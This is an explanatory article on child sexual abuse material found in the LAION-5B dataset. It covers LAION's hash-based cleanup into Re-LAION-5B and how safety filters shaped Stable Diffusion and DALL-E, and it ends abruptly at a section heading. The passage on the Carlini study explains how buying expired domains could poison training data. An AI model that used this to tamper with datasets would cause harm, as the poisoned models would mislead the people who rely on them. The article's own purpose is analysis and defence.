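Thiel told Hendrix that most of the CSAM his team found had an unsafe score of more than 0.9. LAION says that only 92 of the samples in the findings Thiel sent it in February 2024 had scores below 0.95. If those 92 were among the 3,226 suspected entries, about 97% of the entries had scores of 0.95 or higher.

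The search started with images that had high scores, so the 97% figure does not measure how much CSAM the tag catches. Suppose a dataset contained 3,000 abuse images with high scores and 3,000 with low scores. If a team found 90% of the first group but only 3% of the second, it would have 2,700 images with high scores and 90 with low ones. About 97% of its findings would have high scores, although the tag had missed half of the abuse images.

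Later evidence suggests that the tag flagged most of the known images. LAION compared hash lists with the entire dataset, regardless of score, and nearly all of the matches had very high scores. Some of the hashes came from Thiel, so the comparison was not fully independent of his search. It also provides little evidence about unreported images, or about sexualized pictures of children that look less like adult pornography.

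LAION's filter for illegal images dropped an entry only if the tag flagged it and a later check found signs of a minor. Most of the images Thiel found had been correctly flagged by the tag but missed by the later check, which used CLIP to compare images with a list of words. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the words made little sense, because they expressed legal ideas about age that CLIP had not learned and that people sharing abuse images would not use in a caption. He had no doubt that the check had removed some material, but nobody knows how much, since the investigation could only find what was left.

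A high score did not distinguish the illegal images from the rest, since at most about one in 55,000 of the 176 million entries the classifier flagged was suspected CSAM. Deleting every flagged entry would still have removed all but at most 92 of the suspected entries. LAION would have lost 3% of the dataset, including many harmless pictures of women. Its reasons for keeping flagged images applied only to legal pornography, but because it could not reliably separate that from CSAM, keeping the legal images meant keeping some illegal ones.

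Each organization also expected the next one to deal with the problem. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told the Associated Press that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan what it took from the archive. LAION scanned it, tagged what it found and advised users to filter by the tags. Thiel pointed out that the first models trained on LAION-5B used a broad selection of the data, including images the classifier had flagged.

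### The report's recommendations

The report recommends that dataset makers check images against lists of known CSAM during collection, using a tool such as PhotoDNA or working with organizations such as NCMEC and C3P. Thiel believes that LAION could have removed "100% of all known samples" this way, which is probably too optimistic because perceptual hashing misses some altered copies and the lists keep growing. Collection would still have been the best time to check, because LAION's software downloaded every image to compute its embedding and could have hashed images that later went offline. The main obstacle would have been getting access to the lists or to a service fast enough for billions of images.

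The report recommends limiting datasets scraped from the whole web to research, and training models for public use on smaller, better curated collections. LAION had given similar advice, but its licence did not require anyone to follow it. Because a US law protects children's privacy online, the report also questions whether developers should train on any photographs of children, even harmless ones, without their families' consent.

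The CSAM in LAION-5B came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media. Many platforms check images for known CSAM only when a user uploads them, so they miss images posted before the checks began and images that analysts listed as CSAM only after upload. Thiel suggested to Hendrix that platforms rescan their older content.

The recommendation for existing models mainly concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the report describes as "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Thiel wants developers and hosting sites to withdraw models based on it that have no safety measures, where feasible. Withdrawal would make the models harder to get, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have. "That model is in the hands of many people on their local machines", C3P's Lloyd Richardson told the Associated Press. The company Runway ML removed one version from Hugging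 Face in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The report also recommends that Hugging Face improve how it handles reports of links to abuse material. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested that hosts could use hashes to recognize misused models, as they already do for images.

Thiel opposes using his findings as an argument against open datasets. He could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. He wants companies that keep their training data secret to let outsiders audit it. Jones (2023), in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*, notes that the team scanned only LAION's dataset, so the investigation does not show how it compares with others.

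The report told people who already had LAION-5B, or training sets built from it, to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material". Thiel had first hoped that LAION could simply remove the bad links, but he realized that a public correction limited to those links would reveal which ones they were. He told Hendrix that any version still in use would need much larger changes, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children. He told 404 Media that the datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", except perhaps for copies that researchers could keep and clean.

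## The takedown and the cleaned release, Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published Thiel's report. At first it hoped to finish a safety review and bring LAION-5B back in the second half of January, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. The review took eight months. On August 30, 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, and reported removing 2,236 links to suspected CSAM.

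### Why LAION could not recall the copies

LAION took down LAION-5B, LAION-400M and all the derived datasets it knew of. In its statement that day, LAION said that anyone holding CSAM must delete it immediately under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. LAION had discussed this point with Hamburg's data protection commissioner.

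LAION also urged everyone who had LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected links and images. Removing them was hardly practical, because users had no list of the illegal entries and could not lawfully search for them.

LAION could only appeal to users, because anyone had been able to download the table of links. The table is small compared with the images, and the English part of the cleaned version takes up 467 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Many users had also downloaded the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts the data.

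Other people had also put copies on Hugging Face. The company has since disabled at least two of them. Its notices, titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, mention "legal issues" and refer users to Re-LAION-5B. Unless Hugging Face rewrote the notices later, these copies stayed online for at least eight months after LAION withdrew its own.

People who kept a copy were in an unclear legal position. Thiel told Hendrix that possession laws usually address more intentional conduct than having a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion, and that nobody was quite sure how those laws applied.

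### The dispute over disclosure

LAION complained that it had learned of the investigation from Bloomberg one day before publication. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the responsible organization first, so that it can fix the problem before others exploit it. LAION argued that Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months, and that the lack of notice delayed the takedown.

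Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before publication. He said the study was not "some kind of gotcha", but that people had made serious mistakes at several stages. Stanford does not appear to have answered LAION's complaint publicly.

The complaint has some merit. Thiel's team began work in September 2023, and LAION withdrew the dataset within a day of hearing about the findings, so an earlier warning could have prevented downloads of LAION-5B for some weeks that autumn. It would not have affected existing copies or removed any images from the web. To get the images removed, the team reported their addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which can ask websites to take them down.

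There was also reason to doubt that a private warning would work. Thiel told Hendrix that the person who brought him the original tip had failed to get anyone to act on it. LAION's engineers and Hugging Face had taken seven months to deal with the 2022 report of a suspicious caption. But that report concerned one dead link, and a list of matches confirmed by C3P would have been much harder to ignore.

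### Matching fingerprints from 2023

To clean the dataset, LAION had to identify illegal images without looking at them. It used the cryptographic hashes that it had computed in March 2023 to protect against data poisoning.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had shown that link datasets are easy to tamper with because the pictures at the listed addresses can change. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and put up different images, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets those images with the old captions. For $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Earlier research suggests this can be enough to plant errors in a model.

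As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish a hash of every image so that users can discard any file that has changed. However, this check also rejects images that someone has merely resized, cropped or saved again.

LAION compared its hashes with 16.2 million hashes of images and web addresses from two child protection organizations, the IWF and C3P, and with hashes from Thiel. Because LAION compared only hashes, none of its staff had to open a link.

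| Date in 2024 | Source | Hashes supplied | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 22 | IWF | 1.5 million | 11 |
| March 20 | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| March 26 | IWF, larger list | 2.2 million | 18 (including the first 11) |
| April 24 | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The final counts of 1,129, 18 and 1,714 add up to 2,861, but some entries matched more than one source. Counting each entry once gives a total of 2,236, or about one entry in 2.6 million. LAION says this total includes all 1,008 entries that Stanford had reported as confirmed.

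C3P's list produced about 81 matches per million hashes, and the IWF's about eight. LAION was already working with the IWF before the Stanford report, but checking against the IWF's list alone would have found less than 1% of the 2,236 entries, so dataset makers should probably use several lists. LAION now advises other dataset makers to obtain such lists, because filters alone are not reliable enough, and suggests a joint initiative to make the lists available to researchers.

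### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to CSAM known to the IWF and C3P in July 2024. It reasons that many of the matching links are probably dead, because these organizations work to get the images removed. LAION did not open the links, so it can't tell how many are dead or which of the images were illegal.

The number is a reasonable upper bound on the working links to exact copies of files on the lists. It doesn't cover altered copies of those files, which cryptographic hashes miss, or abuse images that nobody has reported.

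LAION also says that its result "clearly refutes" claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. It bases this on the size of the IWF and C3P lists, which it says represent all the CSAM on the public web known to those organizations. But LAION's own counts show that the lists were incomplete. Together they matched at most 1,147 (1,129 + 18) of the 2,236 entries, so at least 1,089, nearly half, were matched only by Thiel's 3,114 hashes.

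The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many entries both searches missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If no entry was on both organizations' lists, 625 of the 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's hashes were also on one of those lists, or 36%. If the lists found the same share of all the illegal entries, then

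total = 1,147 / 0.36 ≈ 3,100

This estimate is about 40% higher than LAION's upper bound. The method assumes that the two searches were independent, but they were not. C3P had reviewed many of Thiel's findings and may have added them to its list, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Some of Thiel's hashes may also belong to images that are not CSAM, which would make the estimate too high. Like the matching, the estimate leaves out altered copies and most unreported images.

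Another 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION-5B, and LAION does not explain why. If his team found the hashed images through the dataset's links, the files may have changed between the two checks, and LAION's comparison would have missed those entries. Alternatively, some of the hashes may have come from elsewhere.

Some entries may also have had no hash to compare. LAION says it hashed all the original images in early 2023. But the dataset was then about a year old and LAION had not kept the raw images, so it presumably had to download them again and could not hash any that had gone offline.

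LAION also estimates that 1,228 of the 2,236 matching links were dead, reasoning that Stanford had used the same information from C3P and found only 1,008 live ones. This doesn't follow, because Stanford had checked only some hundreds of thousands of entries, and links it never checked could have been live. LAION compares its result only with the 1,008 confirmed entries and not with the 3,226 suspected ones, which already exceed LAION's upper bound.

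Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was "not massively bigger" than what his team had detected, and none of this shows otherwise. He guessed two to five times the count, which would mean about 2,000 to 5,000 entries if he meant the confirmed ones, and about 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant the suspected ones. LAION's figure is near the bottom of the first range.

### The two versions

Removing only the 2,236 entries would have revealed which ones they were, as Thiel had realized, so LAION removed tens of millions of others at the same time. In the version with fewer removals, the 2,236 make up about one in 29,000 of the entries LAION says it filtered out. People with an old copy can clean it by deleting every entry missing from the new table, without learning which ones were illegal.

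The extra removals also offer some protection against abuse images that are not on any list. LAION published two versions with different rules.

| | Re-LAION-5B-research | Re-LAION-5B-research-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Entries removed, besides the matches | Unsafe score above 0.95 and a suspicious caption | Unsafe score above 0.45 |
| Share removed, according to LAION | 1.1% (65 million) | 3.0% (176 million) |
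| Size of the English part (originally 2.32 billion) | 2.16 billion | 2.10 billion |

LAION chose a cutoff of 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99 and the lowest scored 0.95. But Thiel had sent hashes in February for 92 images that scored below 0.95, which is hard to reconcile with that minimum. Perhaps those hashes did not match any entry. If so, the images could still be in the research version, which keeps entries with lower scores unless their hashes match.

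The research version also keeps an image with a score of 0.99 if its caption looks harmless. LAION took its caption keywords from child protection organizations, so they are probably better than the ones it chose itself in 2021. But alt-text is unreliable, and an abuse image may have an ordinary caption. The caption condition lets LAION keep most legal pornography for research, but it also keeps any unlisted abuse images with such captions.

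The research-safe version does not depend on captions. Its 0.45 threshold removes nearly all unlisted abuse images if their scores are similar to those of the listed ones. That similarity is doubtful for pictures that don't resemble adult pornography. The threshold also removes many harmless images, mostly of women if Leu and colleagues' results apply here.

### The missing entries

Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 entries, according to LAION, about 323 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. The filters account for only part of the difference.

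The total seems to describe the research version, because the three parts of the research-safe version that LAION lists on Hugging Face add up to only 5.35 billion entries. LAION says the research version's filter removed 65 million entries, which leaves about 258 million missing entries unexplained. The research-safe version has 500 million fewer entries than the original, but LAION reports removing only 176 million.

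All three parts of the dataset are smaller in the research-safe version than in the original. The English part has about 220 million fewer entries, the part in other languages 200 million fewer, and the part without an identified language 80 million fewer.

LAION does not give a reason, so the two explanations here are guesses. It may have dropped entries that had no hash because their images were already offline in early 2023, which would fit its statement that Re-LAION-5B contains only links it has checked against the lists. It may also have removed duplicates, though only some of them, since *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the original had 700 million duplicate images.

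The missing entries are unlikely to make the dataset less safe, but they matter for research. LAION wants scientists to use Re-LAION-5B as a standard dataset so they can reproduce each other's experiments. If a model trained on it behaves differently from one trained on LAION-5B, the cause could be the safety filters or the 258 million other missing entries.

### The children's photographs that Human Rights Watch found

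During the review, LAION also received complaints about ordinary photographs of children. On June 10, 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that it found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B after examining a tiny part of the dataset. Neither the children nor their families had known about or agreed to this use. Three weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described similar findings for Australian children. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset's images.

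The organization's main concern is that people use image generators trained on such data to make sexual deepfakes of children. It says that training on photographs of real children enables a model to create a convincing likeness of any child. A few hundred photographs among billions would make little difference to this ability, so the argument is about all the pictures of children in the dataset. Privacy is a separate concern that applies even to a single picture.

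LAION says Human Rights Watch gave it 399 links, and that it removed all the matching entries as a precaution, though only some of the links led to private information. There were far fewer links than the 720 children, perhaps because some pictures show several children or because LAION did not receive every link. Human Rights Watch welcomed the removal but noted that it covered only "some" children's photos.

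The methods LAION used against CSAM cannot find these photographs of children. The photographs are legal, so they are not on any hash list, and a good classifier gives them a low unsafe score. Someone has to find each one and report it. Since Human Rights Watch found hundreds in a tiny part of the dataset, a great many probably remain in Re-LAION-5B. Removing them would require a filter for all images of children, one of the larger changes Thiel had suggested.

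LAION has generally placed much of the responsibility on the websites that host the pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues told people who found sensitive pictures of themselves to ask the host to delete them, and offered a form for removing the link from the dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a privacy audit of *DataComp*'s data, describes a person who found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. One of LAION-5B's creators answered that the website was responsible, since LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images".

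A link in LAION-5B led thousands of people to download a picture that few might otherwise have seen. Only LAION could remove that link, though the picture itself would stay online unless its host took it down.

### The argument over open datasets

When LAION released LAION-5B in 2022, it argued that openness would let outsiders investigate dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed. In its account of the cleanup, LAION welcomes Thiel's investigation as an example and compares open datasets to open-source software, which improves because many people inspect it.

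Birhane and colleagues, Thiel and Human Rights Watch could all examine LAION's data without asking permission, which supports the argument. According to a passage from Thiel's report quoted by 404 Media, the developers of Google's image generator Imagen also audited LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google says it used the dataset only for a first research model, which it never released. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the model that LAION used to pick out attractive images. Companies have also used that model on their own private datasets.

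Private collections have had no comparable outside audit. A company that scraped the same websites but kept its data secret has therefore avoided the scrutiny that produced a published count of abuse images in LAION-5B.

The case against openness is that anyone could download the same dataset Thiel used. It gave people working links to abuse images and let developers train models on them, and LAION could not recall the copies. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* concludes from the many commercial models trained on LAION-5B that people can use a public dataset without regard to its creators' intentions. Thiel partly agrees. In an Associated Press article carried by Fortune (2023), he said that LAION should not have released such a dataset openly without much more rigorous checks.

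These positions are compatible, because an open release can be both the only reason anyone found the problem and the reason it spread. People still disagree about whether auditing a dataset requires letting everyone download it. Thiel's team needed the links, the unsafe scores, the embeddings and the hashes, but it did not need anyone else to have them. A dataset maker could give them to approved researchers instead.

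The weakness of such an arrangement is that a company or nonprofit that controls access could turn away the people most likely to find something embarrassing. An independent body could decide who gets access instead, or a law could require access. Checking the images against hash lists before release would help under any of these arrangements.

LAION has slightly restricted access to Re-LAION-5B. To download it from Hugging Face, users must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. This probably won't stop a determined person, but it gives LAION a record of who has the dataset in case it needs to be withdrawn again. LAION still strongly advises against industrial use, although the dataset's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

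LAION's other argument for openness is that scientists can only reproduce a study if they have its data. A link dataset only partly meets this need, because links stop working over time and groups that download it in different years get different collections. Researchers can use the hashes to check whether a picture is still the original, but not to recover one that is no longer online.

### Re-LAION-5B in 2026

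People still download the cleaned dataset. In June 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for the English research-safe part showed 4,269 downloads in the previous month, up from 1,781 a month earlier. A cleaned version of LAION-400M had 2,577 in March. These figures don't show how many people trained a model on the data, since one user can download it repeatedly and others may only look at it.

Merchant and colleagues, for example, built a training dataset from the 2.1 billion entries in the English research-safe part of Re-LAION-5B. They kept images at least 1,024 pixels in both dimensions and not too far from square, which left 39 million. Filters for attractiveness, brightness and legible text reduced these to 19 million. They then had a vision-language model write new captions and used the dataset to further train two image generators. All the filters they describe concern image quality, so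 their dataset's safety depends on LAION's cleaning.

Hugging Face's list of 33 models trained on the English part is misleading because a reader could easily conclude that all of them were trained on cleaned data. The list includes versions of the language model IDEFICS last updated in October 2023, two months before the takedown and ten months before the cleaned release. The old dataset's address now leads to the new page, so the list has apparently carried over models trained on the original.

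LAION does not seem to have updated the dataset much since its release. The files of the research-safe version date from July 2024, and in mid-2026 the page for its English part still had no description of the contents. The IWF and C3P have since identified more abuse images, including old ones that may have been online when LAION collected its links. LAION could check for these by comparing its stored hashes with newer lists, again without opening a link. Anyone who had already downloaded Re-LAION-5B or built a smaller dataset from it would then have to remove the new matches too.

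## Stable Diffusion: what filtering the training data changes in a model

Cleaning LAION's dataset did not change the models already trained on the old version. Stable Diffusion is the best documented of these models because its developers disclosed the LAION subsets and most of the filters they used. They did not use the unsafe score to filter training data for the first versions. They applied it very strictly for version 2.0, then relaxed the filter within weeks for version 2.1.

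### Version 1: no filter on the unsafe score

Stable Diffusion learns by removing artificial noise from training images with the help of their captions. Its first versions came from CompVis, a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes how Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser trained versions 1.1 to 1.4. They began with the English part of LAION-5B and ran 237,000 training steps on 2,048 images each, for a total of 485 million images, or about a fifth of the English part. They continued with 170 million high-resolution images, and then with subsets chosen for size, attractiveness and a lack of watermarks.

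Rombach and Esser took the watermark scores from LAION's metadata. The same metadata included unsafe scores, but Rombach and Esser list no filter based on them. They do warn that LAION-5B contains adult material and "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

The company Runway ML released version 1.5 in October 2022. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), this version built on the work at CompVis, used computing power supplied by Stability AI, and again drew its training data from LAION-5B.

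### Version 2.0: a threshold of 0.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, Rombach and Esser trained it from scratch on images with an unsafe score of at most 0.1. The model card calls this threshold "conservative" and describes the filter as a partial remedy for the adult and violent content in LAION-5B.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child safety as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", he wrote on the chat service Discord, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He concluded that one of the two had to be removed. Anyone can download an open model, run it privately and change it, so its developer can't check what users make with it.

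Some users accused the company of censorship. Mostaque answered that they could train the model further on NSFW images themselves, and that it is much easier to add content to a model than to remove it. His answer conflicts with his reason for the filter, because it means that filtering the original data does not stop users of an open model from adding such content later.

### Why version 2.1 relaxed the filter

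Users also complained that version 2.0 was bad at drawing people. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It said the new filter still removed adult content but had fewer false positives. The post doesn't mention child safety.

According to *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Microsoft's copy of the model's documentation, Stability AI trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1, and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. The looser 0.98 filter applied to only about 8% of all the training steps, including those for version 2.0. The documentation's section on training data still lists only the 0.1 threshold, so someone who reads only that section would think the strict filter had applied throughout.

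The complaints are what one would expect from such a low threshold, because images with lower scores are more likely to be safe. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert LAION's scores into probabilities (40% NSFW images in the classifier's training data and 2% in LAION-5B), an image with a score of 0.98 has a 60% chance of being unsafe, so a filter removes about two safe images for every three unsafe ones at that score. Among images scoring 0.5, it removes 33 safe images for each unsafe one, and among those scoring 0.1, it removes 294.

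This loss mostly affects images of people, especially women. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's classifier wrongly flags images of women far more often than images of men even at a threshold of 0.7, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 can only increase the number of images flagged.

The filter may not explain all the complaints, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that turns a written description into numbers. Fortune (2022) reports that Mostaque attributed the model's trouble with celebrities and artists' styles to the encoder, and only the missing NSFW content to the cleaned data. According to Stability AI, version 2.1 drew people better than 2.0 even though it kept the new encoder. This suggests that the filter mattered, though the additional training could also have helped.

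By 2024, the same score had served several purposes:

| Where the score was used | Images removed | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Above 0.1 | Keep sexual content out of an open model |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | Above 0.45 | Remove pornography along with unlisted abuse images |
| LAION-5B's suggested setting | Above 0.5 | Let users choose a safer subset |
| Re-LAION-5B-research | Above 0.95, if the caption is also suspicious | Remove likely abuse images but keep most pornography |
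| Stable Diffusion 2.1, last phase | Above 0.98 | Keep more pictures of people |

The best of these thresholds depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to exclude illegal images may accept losing many harmless ones, while one who wants a model that draws people well may not.

### What OpenAI's filter did to images of women

OpenAI faced the same choice in 2022, when it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator, DALL-E 2. In a post about the filtering, OpenAI explains that it preferred losing good images to keeping bad ones, because it could train the model on more data later, while removing something the model had already learned would be much harder.

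OpenAI trained its own classifiers, starting with a few hundred examples for each category. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that a classifier had flagged at a very low threshold, most of which were harmless. To reduce misses, software searched for images similar to those the classifier tended to get wrong, and people labelled these too. This second step added the difficult cases that LAION's training set probably lacked.

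The finished filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's rules. To see what this changed, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier generator GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content when prompted for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men.

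The captions showed the same effect. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspects this happened because the original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often and the classifiers may have been biased.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its simplified example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Only a third of the remaining pictures show dogs, but counting each of them twice restores the balance. For the real dataset, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered version, and calculated the weight from its answer:

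weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered version, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The kinds of images that the filter often removed get high weights, and nobody has to decide in advance which groups to correct for.

With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" changed by only 1% each, in opposite directions, so the gap between the changes fell from 8 percentage points to 2. OpenAI swaps the two words when it repeats the original figures, so it is unclear which one ended up slightly too rare. The weights don't restore variety, because the model trains on the same surviving pictures of women more often. They could also be high for explicit images that the filter missed, since those resemble the ones it removed. OpenAI used a weak classifier to set the weights so that it would not just reproduce the filter's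 decisions, which probably limits this problem.

A year later, OpenAI also relaxed its filters. For DALL-E 3, it let more images through its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content, partly to reduce the bias against images of women (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). OpenAI could take this risk more easily than Stability AI because DALL-E 3 runs on OpenAI's servers, where software checks both the requests and the finished pictures. During development, the recall of the check for sexual images rose from 73.5% to 93.9% on pictures from an early trial. On another test set, its false positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

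### Did the illegal images give models the ability?

By 2023, offenders were using models derived from Stable Diffusion to produce abuse images. A June 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn linked this to advances in generating realistic adult pornography, which offenders had repurposed. The suspected explanation was that a model could combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children, even if it had not been trained on any illegal pictures.

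Thiel's December report added a second possible cause, the CSAM in the training data. He writes in the abstract that he set out to measure "to what degree CSAM itself may have played a role" in training. His counts show that the material was available to the models, but not how much a model learned from it. He told Hendrix that the first models had trained on abuse images, pictures of children and adult pornography, and that the combination made them able to produce CSAM. Thorn also names both causes in its account of version 1.5.

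A rough calculation suggests that combination was the larger factor. If suspected CSAM was as common in the English part of LAION-5B as in the whole dataset, the first 485 million training images for version 1.1 included about 270 suspected abuse images. They also included about 14 million images with an unsafe score above 0.5. Even if Thiel found only a fifth of the illegal images, there were about 10,000 flagged images for each illegal image. Many of the flagged images were harmless, but legal pornography would still have far outnumbered the abuse images.

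Even a rare kind of image can affect a model, though, if the same picture is repeated in the training data. When OpenAI tested an early model with 50,000 captions from its training data, the model reproduced a training picture in a few hundred cases. All of these pictures had many near-duplicates in the dataset. After OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, it found no more reproduced pictures. Rombach and Esser did not remove duplicates for version 1 and noticed that it had memorized some repeated images. A model could therefore have learned a particular victim's likeness from an abuse image that occurred many times in LAION-5B, even if the image added little to the model's general ability.

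The obvious experiment would be to train two models on data that differs only in the illegal images and compare what they can produce, but that would require possessing and generating CSAM. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, includes a table of legal powers showing that only law enforcement may do both in the United States. Kale and colleagues add that law enforcement agencies may lack the money or expertise to run it.

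Stable Diffusion's history comes fairly close to such an experiment. The filter for version 2.0 removed most pornography, and the filter for version 2.1 let in more sexual content. LAION later found that nearly all the known abuse images scored above 0.99, so both filters excluded nearly all of them. If version 2.1 were more capable of producing CSAM than version 2.0, the added sexual content would be a likelier cause than the known abuse images. But the added images were probably less explicit than those still excluded, abuse images not on any hash list may have had lower scores, and the comparison would still require an illegal test.

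Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both. Given enough examples of each, the models could still generate blond people wearing glasses. This shows that a model can combine two features it has only seen separately, though hair and glasses may be easier to combine than other things. The result does not rule out an effect from the illegal images in LAION-5B.

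The two explanations call for different remedies. Hash matching removes known abuse images, which is worthwhile under either explanation because the images are illegal and their use harms the victims again. But if a model can generate abuse images by combining what it learned from legal sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, a dataset with no illegal images could still produce a dangerous model, and developers would have to avoid training the same model on both kinds of content.

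### Testing whether a filter protects a model

Mostaque had chosen to remove the sexual content. Some child safety organizations instead recommend removing images of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. In July 2026, the German research centre CISPA announced that this gives only limited protection (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*). The announcement was based on *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

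The team first tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children, using the images, the captions or both. The best method found 94% of the pictures of children but needed a lot of computation. If 5% of the images in the English part of LAION-5B showed children, this method would leave about 7 million of those images in the data.

In the second part, Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. They used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for CSAM and had people judge whether the generated images showed one. Because a person who wants to misuse a model can keep trying, the researchers measured how much effort it took to get such a picture. Filtering increased the effort only modestly, though it also made the children in the images look older. The researchers conclude that the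 filter gives limited protection to closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, and none to open models, which users can alter.

The filter also affected harmless requests. Models trained on filtered data had difficulty drawing playgrounds. When the prompt was for a mother, the unfiltered models often showed a woman with a baby, while the filtered models left out the baby and drew a noticeably older woman. As with OpenAI's filter, removing one kind of picture also removed things that tended to appear with it.

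The study is strong evidence against relying on current filters that detect children. It is weaker evidence about filters for sexual content, which the team did not test because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define. The study cites research showing that Stable Diffusion 2.x could generate explicit images despite its filter. OpenAI's researchers went further with one model and removed all pictures of people from its training data. They could not then get it to draw people with ordinary prompts, but few users would want a model with that limit.

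A much more accurate filter might also do better. Kale and colleagues point to research in which models needed a minimum number of examples before they could combine two features, so a filter that left fewer might prevent this. They leave open whether removing 99.9% of the relevant images would be enough. In a dataset of billions, removing that share could still leave many thousands.

### Auditing models without producing images

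Filtering cannot guarantee that a model is safe, so models also need to be tested. Testers usually ask a model for harmful output and look at the result, but doing this for CSAM is illegal in the United States, whatever the tester's purpose. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that produces no images.

It applies to add-ons called LoRAs, small files that specialize an existing image generator in a particular style, person or kind of content. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that users of a single hosting platform trained hundreds of thousands of them in one month. Their method feeds random noise into a generator with the add-on installed, records the numbers inside the network at several stages, and stops before a picture forms. It repeats this many times and averages the results:

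fingerprint = (1/m) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

Here m is the number of random inputs, and each h is the average internal response to one of them. A classifier then learns to distinguish the fingerprints of harmful add-ons from those of harmless ones.

The team first trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the datasets and training settings so that the classifier could not rely on incidental differences. Simpler classifiers that directly used the numbers stored in the add-on sometimes scored higher, but partly by detecting which dataset the add-on came from, which would be little help with an unfamiliar dataset. For the final test, the researchers worked with authorized organizations to examine add-ons that offenders had specialized for CSAM. The method identified these with 100% accuracy, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal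 AI-generated content* (2026), a press release about the study.

That result is encouraging, but a platform would also need to know the false positive rate on its own uploads. With 300,000 new add-ons a month, a rate of 1% would mean 3,000 wrong flags. The method covers only add-ons trained directly on the harmful content, not combinations of several add-ons. It also doesn't measure what the underlying generator learned from its original data, so it can't show whether the illegal images in LAION-5B affected Stable Diffusion.

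*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examines whether an add-on's purpose can be identified from its stored numbers alone. The tests use only lawful material, with the age of the people shown as the closest permissible substitute for CSAM.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

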